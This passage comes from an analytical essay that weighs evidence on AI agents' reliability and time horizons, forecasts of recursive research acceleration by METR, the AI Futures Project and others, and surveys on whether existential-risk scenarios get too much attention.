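| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 9% | 26% |
| 16 hours | 1% | 17% |

GPT-5 did worse on short tasks than a constant error rate would predict, and its fitted success rate falls much more slowly than predicted on long ones. METR had few long tasks, so the figures for them depend partly on the shape of curve it chose. But Claude Opus 4.6 later solved most of METR's tasks of more than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably.

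Another possible reason why the curve is so flat is that agents find some tasks much harder than others of the same length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had independently had a 50% chance of success, six attempts would all have had the same result on only about 3% of the tasks. Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. Repeated attempts by one system at one task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if METR's fitted curves were right and the attempts were independent.

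LeCun's formula, which assumes a single error rate, therefore fits these data badly. Agents often fail because they can't do a particular task, and then a second attempt seldom helps. This makes practical experience valuable, because an engineer can learn which tasks an agent always gets right.

Errors can still compound when nothing alerts the agent to them, and some can't be undone. An agent that misreads what a customer wants may build the wrong thing for hours without seeing an error message, and one that deletes a database can't restore it by trying again. METR's original study found that agents did worse on messier tasks, as one would expect if they depend on clear feedback. So the argument from compounding errors is stronger for office work with vague goals than for programming, where most of the long-horizon results come from.

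### Freelance projects

In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, a test in which agents attempt real paid freelance projects. An agent succeeds if judges consider its work at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. That same month, Karpathy said agents "just don't work". In November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%.

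An agent that fails on most projects can still save time. Suppose a project takes a professional ten hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes one. Trying the agent first and redoing the failures takes 10.75 hours on average at a success rate of 2.5%, which is longer than doing the project without it. At 41.3% it takes about 6.9 hours, which saves nearly a third of the time. The agent becomes worthwhile once it succeeds more than 10% of the time, assuming that it costs little to run and the checker misses nothing. If checking took five hours, even 41.3% would not be enough. Two practitioners whose checking times differ could therefore see the same failure rate and reasonably disagree about whether agents are useful.

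They may also be using different models. Anthropic reports that both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra score about 21%, half the score of Claude Fable 5.2. A freelancer who judges agents by either of the weaker models would underestimate the best one, even if they judged the work they saw correctly.

These results show that agents can do more than tidy programming exercises, but they cannot yet replace freelancers in general, because 59% of the projects fell short of what the professional delivered.

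### Research tasks inside OpenAI

Company records cover real work rather than tests. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour.

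Human direction still mattered a great deal. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, leaving out cases where it was uncertain. People still set the research priorities, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

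EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises figures that OpenAI published in November on tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Applying METR's formula to the middle of each range gives a rough 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 15 minutes in October, up from about 50 minutes in March. The October figure is far below the working week that METR's newer tasks imply for the best models. The rough 80% horizon is about 16 minutes, close to the 12 minutes that Naam estimated from OpenAI's data. When Naam compared the same models on both measures, the benchmark-based 80% horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one, down from the ratio of 133 he found for the most capable models in September.

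Part of the gap may come from what the two measures count. When a researcher steps in to save time, the task counts as one the agent did not complete unaided, even though the agent might have finished it alone. If researchers delegate harder work as agents improve, the success rate will also rise more slowly than the agents' ability, and OpenAI warns that the figures do not isolate changes in capability. But real tasks depend on knowledge of the company's code and plans, which METR deliberately leaves out of its tests. Employers need agents that can handle such tasks, so the lower figures are probably the better guide to autonomy in real work.

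Success also varied widely by type of task. From August to mid-October, agents completed 79% of the jobs that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models and serve them to users. Engineers who did different kinds of work could therefore reasonably disagree about how reliable agents were.

OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. These researchers use the newest agents every day, but the question was hypothetical, and the 2025 trial showed how wrong experienced users can be about such benefits. How much they use the agents is somewhat better evidence. In October, the median researcher's daily use would have cost $2,400 at list prices. OpenAI pays less than that for its own models, though, and heavy use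 does not show that the work was worth the cost.

### Use in ordinary businesses

Adoption is much slower outside the AI companies. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), although the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. None of these figures distinguishes asking a chatbot for advice from letting an agent finish a job alone, so they give only a loose upper limit on the rate of autonomous use.

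The financial effects are modest so far. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported some effect of AI on operating profit, a share no higher than before. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that output per hour grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, at the low end of the range for the past two years. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

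These figures support practitioners who say that AI has changed ordinary work less than the public debate suggests, but national statistics are too coarse to show what agents can do. If the 16% of employees who use AI every day each produced 10% more per hour, and were otherwise typical workers, total output per hour would rise by only 1.6%. A rise of that size over two or three years would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Firms also need time to reorganise work and decide who checks the results, so productivity could stay flat for a while even if agents were already reliable enough for many jobs.

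## Forecasts of fast growth in autonomy and the case for slower growth

Someone who extrapolates the trend in time horizons will expect agents to do a month's work alone before 2030, while someone who starts from the modest productivity figures will expect much slower change. The case for fast growth also includes the claim that agents will take over more and more of AI research, and that this research will then produce better agents sooner than the trend implies.

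### Continuing the trend

If a time horizon *H* doubles every *D* months, the wait until it reaches a target *T* is:

Months to target = *D* × log₂(*T* / *H*)

In May 2026 METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours. Reaching eight hours would take 1.4 doublings, and reaching a working month of 167 hours would take 5.8.

| Target at 80% success | If the horizon doubles every four months | If it doubles every seven months |
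|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | October 2026 | February 2027 |
| 167 hours | April 2028 | September 2029 |

METR originally estimated the doubling time at seven months. Early in 2026 *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's revised figures, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Faisal gives the same rate for the longer tasks that METR introduced in November. The forum post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 because of limits on spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. Companies can raise this spending faster than their total spending on computing only while it is a small share of the total. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet.

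If the best agents can already succeed half the time on tasks that take a person a working week, that task length has to double about twice more to reach a working month. This would happen in July 2027 at the faster rate, or in early 2028 if the length doubles every seven months.

These dates assume that the doubling time stays fixed, that the starting figure is right and that METR's tasks resemble the work people care about. An error in the starting figure would have a limited effect on the dates. The factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler found possible would shift them by 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the faster rate in the table.

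The choice of tasks matters more. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates a 50% horizon about 20 times METR's figure for software tasks that are cheap and easy to check. The difference equals 4.3 doublings, or 17 months of progress at the faster rate. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the horizon was a third to a half of METR's figure.

The gap is bigger in OpenAI's internal records, where the 80% horizon is roughly 16 minutes, 9.3 doublings short of a working month. The 50% horizon implied by those records doubled about every five months between March and October. If the 80% horizon grows at the same rate, it will reach a working month on OpenAI's own tasks in the summer of 2030, more than two years after the earlier date in the table. This trend rests on only two measurements, but the calculation shows that the two sides could agree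 on the growth rate and still make forecasts that differ by years.

### How research could speed up

METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before is the main evidence that AI research has begun to accelerate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises how METR reached it. Over 11 weeks, a small team interviewed about 15 employees and examined staff surveys, data on computing and staffing, and the performance of released and unreleased models. They were confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the acceleration. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025.

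Cotra works out how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to work to double the pace of AI progress there. A company improves its models by using more computing power and by finding methods that get more out of it. If each normally supplies half of the progress, and computing power grows as before, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

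Finding new methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, and the computing power for experiments stays on its old path, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour:

Increase in labour needed = (increase in the pace of discovery)²

Doubling the pace then takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times. It would be as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passed outside, rather than a team of ten people.

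Staff at Anthropic reported a similar figure, about 12, in informal polls. But METR treats these polls as very loose evidence, and the developers in its 2025 trial misjudged even the direction of the effect. The estimate of a doubling is also uncertain. According to Lorica, it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Under Cotra's assumptions, an acceleration of 1.4 would require methods to improve only 1.8 times as fast, which would take about three times the labour, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find.

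### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project puts dates on this argument with a model of when AI will reach certain milestones. One is an "automated coder", at which point a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Another is a "superhuman AI researcher", at which point the company would rather lose all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers but no AI. The model also forecasts when AI will beat top experts at virtually every task.

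Early versions used METR's time horizons to date the automated coder. That was a weak point, because nobody knows which horizon would be long enough, or whether any finite one would be. In August 2026 the group's forecasters began to rely more on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the simplest version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a constant rate:

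Months to automated coder = *D* × log₂((target uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. These estimates give 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and an automated coder in May 2028. If the present uplift is instead 1.04, which Kokotajlo took from METR's second trial as roughly a lower bound, the date moves to spring 2030. If it is 4, the average that Anthropic's staff reported in April, the date is September 2027. The forecast therefore varies by more than two and a half years depending on the present uplift, which nobody has measured well.

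### How the group's dates have moved

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described AI automating all coding and then reaching superintelligence during 2027. Many readers took this as a prediction that it would probably happen that year. In November 2025 the group added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year when they published, but that their median dates were somewhat later. A forecaster can consider 2027 more likely than any other year and still think it will probably happen later.

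During 2025 the group moved its forecasts to later dates, and by the end of the year Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder was late 2029. In April 2026, after agents had improved at coding faster than the group expected, he moved it to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project. The August update changed the dates only slightly.

By July 2026, after seeing later data, the group had raised its estimate of how fast events were moving from 65% to about 75% of the scenario's pace. This figure is an average, and progress varied widely between areas. The group estimated that AI was speeding up research far less than the scenario had predicted for that point, while the leading companies' revenue was close to the prediction and later exceeded it. The scenario also predicted that the Chinese government would consolidate the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which did not happen.

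Then METR published its report on Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took it to mean that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help, which is close to attributing 80% of a doubling to AI (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). That would put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the scenario. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By 10 November everyone in the group thought one would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development substantially. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

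They reached these dates by several methods.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments are worth running | July or September 2027 |
| Continue the growth in the speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Continue the automation of research tasks at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Continue the growth in the speedup per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
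| Keep only the runs of the full model that match an AI-driven speedup of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The agreement between the methods is weak evidence because most of them draw on METR's report or on what Anthropic and its staff have reported about themselves. If the speedup reported in those sources is too high, most of these dates are too early. The February date also depends on assumptions about the recent past. It moves later if the model must also match a speedup of 1.2 in May, since this rules out many of the runs with the fastest growth.

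### Sentinel and Dwarkesh Patel

Sentinel, a group of forecasters who monitor large-scale risks, moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, connects such revisions to signs that AI is speeding up research and might create a runaway loop. The LEAP expert panel's median date for AGI is more than twenty years later than Sentinel's new date, although the definitions differ.

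Karpathy had explained his ten-year estimate in an interview with Patel, who has also changed his mind. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Some of his evidence comes from AI companies. The tenth of OpenAI's researchers who use AI most increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 a day by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. These figures show that researchers rely on agents much more than before, but they are only indirect evidence of how much faster the research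 is going.

Progress in mathematics was the bigger influence. In 2024 models could barely solve high-school competition problems, and in 2026 an OpenAI model solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. Patel accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's point that AI has shown little sign of asking deep questions or founding new fields of mathematics. He thinks this matters less in AI research, where a company mainly wants to know whether a method improves models and has little need for a theory of why. Much progress there comes from combining known ideas and trying many of them. Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Researchers knew its central idea before the 2017 paper that introduced the design, and one of his friends argues that someone could have invented it two years earlier.

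One weakness of this comparison is that a computer can check a finished proof with certainty and little computation, whereas testing a new training method takes chips and time. A method that works in a small model may also fail in a large one. Agents that can work on a thousand ideas therefore help most when a company has the chips and time to test them all.

After the essay appeared, a reader who uses AI at work every day told Patel that he saw nothing like what it described. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) concedes much of the reader's argument. He had argued for a year and a half that models' inability to learn on the job limits their usefulness, and he still thinks it "totally wrong" that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. But his forecast depends on what models do for AI research, which an engineer at an ordinary firm does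 not see.

### Capability, application and adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slower change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They call AI "normal" because they expect its effects to spread over decades, through institutions that people continue to control. The term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they also apply it to electricity and the internet.

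Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of products and from their adoption. A better model changes little until somebody turns it into a useful application. People and firms then have to learn to use it and reorganise their work before they get most of the benefit. Each stage can only go so fast, so faster progress in methods need not bring faster change in the economy. When factories replaced steam engines with electric motors, productivity hardly improved at first. The large gains came about forty years later, after owners had rebuilt their factories to take advantage of electricity.

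They expect adoption to be slower still where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers checked it in practice, it missed two thirds of cases. It had learned to use existing antibiotic prescriptions as a signal, so some of the cases it recognised were ones doctors had already found. Hospitals learn about such faults only by trying a tool on real patients, which they have good reason to do cautiously.

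Recent evidence from software fits this account. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays an Ars Technica report on a study in which coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people could not review the code any faster. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor responded to METR's November results by saying that a fuller understanding would take much more work, which is consistent with his other views.

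People who expect fast growth can accept nearly all of this and still disagree with the conclusion. An AI company can use its new model in its own research and reorganise its staff around it within weeks, without waiting for hospitals or factories to change. If AI improves mainly through this internal use, slow adoption elsewhere would delay the benefits to the economy without delaying the next model. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore works better as a forecast of AI's effects on ordinary work than of what the most capable agents will be able to do. To argue that those agents will improve slowly, sceptics need reasons to think that progress will be slow even inside AI companies.

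### Doubts about the feedback loop

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast in November 2026. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil puts the chance of AI being better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Erdil traces the difference mainly to the "software-only singularity", the idea that AI could keep improving AI research with a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data, until years of progress happen in months. He thinks the evidence is too weak for high confidence that such a loop would get far before it stalled, and gives it a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years.

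Suppose an improvement in software lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, and they do twice as much research. Progress accelerates if the next improvement of the same size takes less than twice as much research as the last one, and slows if it takes more than twice as much. Scarce computing power for experiments makes the condition for acceleration stricter. In Cotra's square-root model, doubling the number of researchers makes research only 1.4 times as fast, so the next improvement would have to take less than 1.4 times as much research.

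Nobody knows these numbers for the coming years. Kokotajlo expects that once AI has automated research, weaknesses such as the models' need for huge amounts of data will "melt away relatively quickly". Erdil wants more evidence before relying on that prediction.

In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) disputes how much the Anthropic report shows. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in the power used for experiments. If computing power for experiments grew at twice its usual rate, that alone would make overall progress about 1.24 times as fast. Tadepalli thinks it very likely grew faster than usual, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments.

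Tadepalli also doubts that AI has sped up researchers as much as the acceleration seems to require. In the model Tadepalli uses, if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. OpenAI's researchers, asked about a similar trade-off, said they would have given up 40% of their team. That implies that AI makes each of them about 1.3 times as fast, and that AI labour makes overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

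This comparison probably understates the speedup. OpenAI's question compared the newest models with GPT-5.2, which was already a capable coding model, so the answers leave out any speedup from GPT-5.2 itself. They also come from a different company. Tadepalli expects the true figure to be a little higher than the survey implies. The argument about experiments is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of their own productivity.

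Even a large speedup in AI research might not quickly lead to AI that beats experts in other fields. Tadepalli points out that people who expect slow progress often think that getting from one to the other depends on data from outside AI research, which takes time to collect. METR did not study that step. A model could become excellent at designing training runs and still lack the data it would need to learn to manage a construction project.

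### What the two sides disagree about

A pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried to identify where forecasters disagree. Soon after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, they questioned eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. The main question was whether AI progress would triple in speed, so that two years brought as much growth in "effective compute" as the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines growth in computing power with improvements in methods. The median expert gave this tripling a 20% chance of happening before 2029, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%.

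The groups' forecasts moved closer when they were asked to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median was then 20.5% and the superforecasters' 18%. Supposing high scores on RE-Bench, whose problems take about a day, made little difference because many participants already expected them. Results on month-long projects could therefore narrow this part of the dispute, and METR is now building tasks of roughly that kind.

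Experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about the consequences of AI progress. The survey asked about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a doubling of the world's energy use within a year. The experts' median estimate was above 18% for each event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when asked to suppose that progress had tripled or even increased tenfold, but a gap remained. Experts generally took a tripling to mean that AGI had arrived, while many superforecasters thought that physical limits and human decisions would prevent such extreme events.

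With only 18 participants, some of whose answers differed by several orders of magnitude, the medians could easily change with a different sample. All eight experts also had some experience of forecasting AI trends, so they do not represent machine-learning researchers in general. But a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago supports a similar conclusion. It attributes disagreement about AI's economic effects mainly to differing views of what capable AI would do to the economy, and less to differing views of how soon it will arrive. Better measurements of time horizons would therefore leave much of the dispute unresolved. For example, an economist and an AI researcher could agree on when an automated coder will arrive and still expect very different growth rates afterwards.

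### Do frequent revisions count against a forecaster?

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecast dates at least four times since April 2025. These revisions alone don't show that its methods fail, because forecasters should respond to new evidence. Revisions are a problem if their direction is predictable, because a forecaster who expects to move a date earlier next quarter should move it now. The group moved its dates later in 2025 and earlier three times in 2026. If each change were equally likely to go either way, three in a row would go the same way a quarter of the time, so this pattern is not suspicious by itself.

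The size of November's change is harder to defend. In August the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 or more in November. Suppose someone really believed that 4%, and that a report like METR's is ten times as likely to appear if the speedup is real as if it is not. The probability should then rise to about 29%:

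(0.04 × 10) / (0.04 × 10 + 0.96) ≈ 0.29

Most of the methods in the November update instead assume the speedup is real. The forecasters can answer that the 4% came from the model alone, which they had never fully trusted. This is reasonable, but it means that their forecasts depend heavily on judgement and that the model's exact dates suggest more precision than it has. They are still investigating why the model was wrong and have no firm conclusion.

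The revisions by the AI Futures Project, Sentinel and Patel are also not three independent judgements. Patel and the AI Futures Project both relied on METR's report, and Patel thanks Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for help with his essay. When three forecasters name similar dates in the same month, they may all be relying on one piece of evidence. Tadepalli finds it suspicious that people update so readily in one direction.

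### The record of each camp

Forecasters who expected fast growth have been more accurate about capabilities. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did better but still underestimated it. So did Todd, although critics had accused him of believing company hype. He found that mostly only company leaders had been too optimistic, and "only a little". That description is generous, since by his own rule of thumb, things they promised within six months took between six and 18 months.

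Kokotajlo also made an earlier forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), which described chatbots that write notes to themselves before answering, and then agents. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, judges that the forecast's technical predictions mostly held up but its political and cultural ones mostly did not. Nardo argues that politics and economics will increasingly determine what happens with AI, and that extrapolating trends works badly for them. If so, success at predicting capabilities is weaker evidence that someone can predict how governments will respond or how much harm a more capable system will do.

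Narayanan and Kapoor can point to the modest effects on productivity and profits so far, which fit their view that adoption lags behind capability. But most forecasters who expect fast growth in capabilities would not have predicted large effects by 2026 either, so the figures are weak evidence for either view over the other. The essay's forecast of "decades" also cannot be proved wrong soon. An earlier test would require Narayanan and Kapoor to forecast a number, such as the share of working hours that agents will handle alone in 2030.

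Erdil and Kokotajlo have at least given probabilities for the same event, AI surpassing every human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts it at 50% or more and Erdil at 20% or less. If it happens, Kokotajlo will have given the outcome at least 2.5 times the probability Erdil did (0.5 / 0.2). If it does not, Erdil will have given the outcome at least 1.6 times the probability Kokotajlo did (0.8 / 0.5). Neither result would show that one of them forecasts well in general. Erdil has also made predictions that can be checked sooner. By next year he expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and AI-controlled robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence.

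## Whether strong-AI scenarios get too much attention

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about how soon AI will surpass human experts. Many practitioners complain that the public debate spends too much time on that event, whenever it comes. Their argument includes both factual claims and value judgements, and researchers have tested some of the factual claims.

### The overemphasis argument

The argument reached a wide audience in spring 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Gebru, Bender and their co-authors, who had written about the costs of ever larger language models in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), replied that month. They wrote that the harms of AI are already here and come from the people and companies that deploy it. They named the exploitation of workers, the taking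 of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought fearmongering and hype overshadowed them.

In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Nature* responded in June with an editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* (2023). Its editors argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages competition between nations and investment in AI, which helps the companies and weakens the case for regulating them. They also objected that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic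 Risks* adds that critics think focusing too much on future scenarios distracts society from problems such as discrimination, privacy and labour rights.

Put together, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Scenarios of strong AI are speculative.
2. They take up a large share of the attention that people give to AI.
3. Attention is limited, so the harms that AI already causes get less of it.
4. AI companies gain from the impression that their products are so powerful.
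5. Therefore people should pay less attention to these scenarios and more to present harms.

The speculative nature of strong-AI scenarios does not by itself show that they get too much attention, because a speculative topic that takes up little time does little damage. That conclusion also requires evidence about how much attention the scenarios get and what they push aside.

### The University College London survey

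O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) surveyed AI researchers to find out whether the public debate reflects their views (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). They collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers on a preprint server since 2020 and emailed a random sample of 99,516. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024 and offered no payment. The reported response rate of 7.6% includes everyone who started the survey, but the team analysed answers from only 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited. Most of these respondents (77%) worked at universities or research organisations.

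The UCL team thought that asking researchers for the probability of extinction, as surveys such as Grace's do, hides how varied and uncertain their views are. The team asked an open question instead: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into about 50 categories, with up to three categories per answer. The table shows some of the categories.

| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
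|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Poor public understanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI, such as superintelligent systems | 2.0% |
| Unspecified fears about safety | 1.6% |
| Loss of human agency or meaning | 1.0% |

Existential risk came sixteenth, with about 126 answers. More researchers named hype than existential risk, and those in companies named hype more often than those elsewhere (7% against 4%), which fits the practitioner's complaint. Only 9% of respondents thought that the risks of AI outweigh its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in an official 2023 survey.

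This is good evidence that, in mid-2024, few researchers would have put extinction at the top of the agenda. O'Donovan and colleagues also conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, rather than as potential superintelligence. That conclusion is doubtful, because someone who worries most about misuse today can still expect much stronger systems later, and 51% of their respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, while 24% disagreed. The survey didn't define AGI, though, so some of the 51% may have had something modest in mind.

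### Why 3% is not the share who are concerned

A question that asks researchers for only their greatest worry can't measure how many are concerned about extinction. If every researcher had ranked extinction second, the survey would have recorded 0%. Its actual result is therefore compatible with Grace's 2023 survey, in which more than half of the researchers gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. A researcher can give that estimate and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

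The size of each category also depends on how the coders defined it. They counted "alignment and control" separately from "existential risk", although many people worry about losing control of AI because they think it could lead to catastrophe. The last five categories in the table add up to 12%, which is an upper limit because some answers may have fallen into more than one of them. But worries about what people do with AI can be merged too. Nearly 25% of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, making these worries at least twice as common as the last five categories combined.

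Karanam, the survey's main coder, shares some of these reservations. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, she writes that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about the control or alignment of future AI. The share who named existential risk was also about the same in universities and companies, which she takes as a sign that the idea has spread beyond Silicon Valley. She adds that few of those who mentioned misuse gave a specific case. Some may have meant students cheating and others terrorists making weapons, and fear of such weapons is also a fear of catastrophe.

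Some worries about jobs also depend on strong AI. O'Donovan and colleagues' example for this category is a respondent's fear of mass unemployment, because AI "may replace white collar jobs entirely". An AI that could do that would come close to meeting most definitions of AGI. Critics often count job losses among AI's present harms, but this respondent was worried about something that had not happened.

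The answers also predate any company's release of a model trained to reason at length before answering. Even the best model of early 2025 had a 50% time horizon of under an hour. Respondents could not have taken the agents and incidents of 2026 into account.

The sampling error on the 3.4% figure is small, about 0.6 percentage points either way. The low response rate is a bigger problem. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people who answer such surveys are unlikely to represent the whole field, but nobody knows whether this raises or lowers the figure. They also recommend that policymakers work on risks of clear public concern "rather than speculating", so they have a view about the dispute, as critics say the people behind Grace's survey do.

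### The survey reported in November 2026

By contrast, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a more recent survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most capable AI models. Sandle takes this as a sign that unease about the pace of development has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners.

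The two surveys used different questions, so they don't show that researchers changed their minds between 2024 and 2026. The UCL question closest to the subject was whether respondents agreed that "AI should be developed as quickly as possible". Tech Brew (2025) reported that about four in ten opposed this and 29% were in favour. Someone happy with the current speed could oppose both going as fast as possible and slowing down.

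Nearly everyone who wants AI to slow down would presumably disagree that it should go as fast as possible, so the share of UCL respondents who wanted a slowdown was probably no higher than about 40%. If the researchers in the newer survey were similar people, support for slowing down has grown by at least about ten percentage points. But "frontier" development is also narrower than AI development in general, so a researcher who works on medical images could want a handful of companies to slow down and her own field to go faster.

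The choice of respondents matters just as much. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence gave noticeably earlier dates than the other groups, and a difference like that could explain a ten-point gap. The 1,171 company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* can't settle the question either, because they are not a sample of researchers.

Some researchers may also favour a slowdown because of jobs, energy use or the power of a few companies, rather than because extinction is their main worry. Both headline figures could therefore be right even if nobody had changed their mind. O'Donovan and colleagues could check whether views have changed by sending their open question again to authors chosen in the same way.

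### How much attention the scenarios get

Critics who say that extinction dominates the debate usually haven't counted how often it comes up. Karanam refers to headlines full of warnings. O'Donovan and colleagues refer to "the prominence given to these risks in media and policy", but their survey measured only what researchers think.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) analysed 5,846 English-language news articles that mentioned AI, from the six months before and the six months after the launch of ChatGPT. Media attention to AI rose tenfold, and the articles came to associate AI more closely with danger. The kinds of threat that journalists described also changed. These findings support the critics' impression that the tone darkened, but the paper doesn't give the share of coverage about extinction or strong AI.

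The tenfold rise also makes it harder to argue that one topic crowded out another. If a quarter of all articles about AI after the launch had been about extinction, the other three quarters would still have amounted to 7.5 times the coverage of all AI topics before it. A topic can therefore get much more coverage than before even if its share falls. Critics can rightly answer that ministers and parliamentary committees did not gain ten times as much time, which makes policy a better place than newspapers to look for crowding out.

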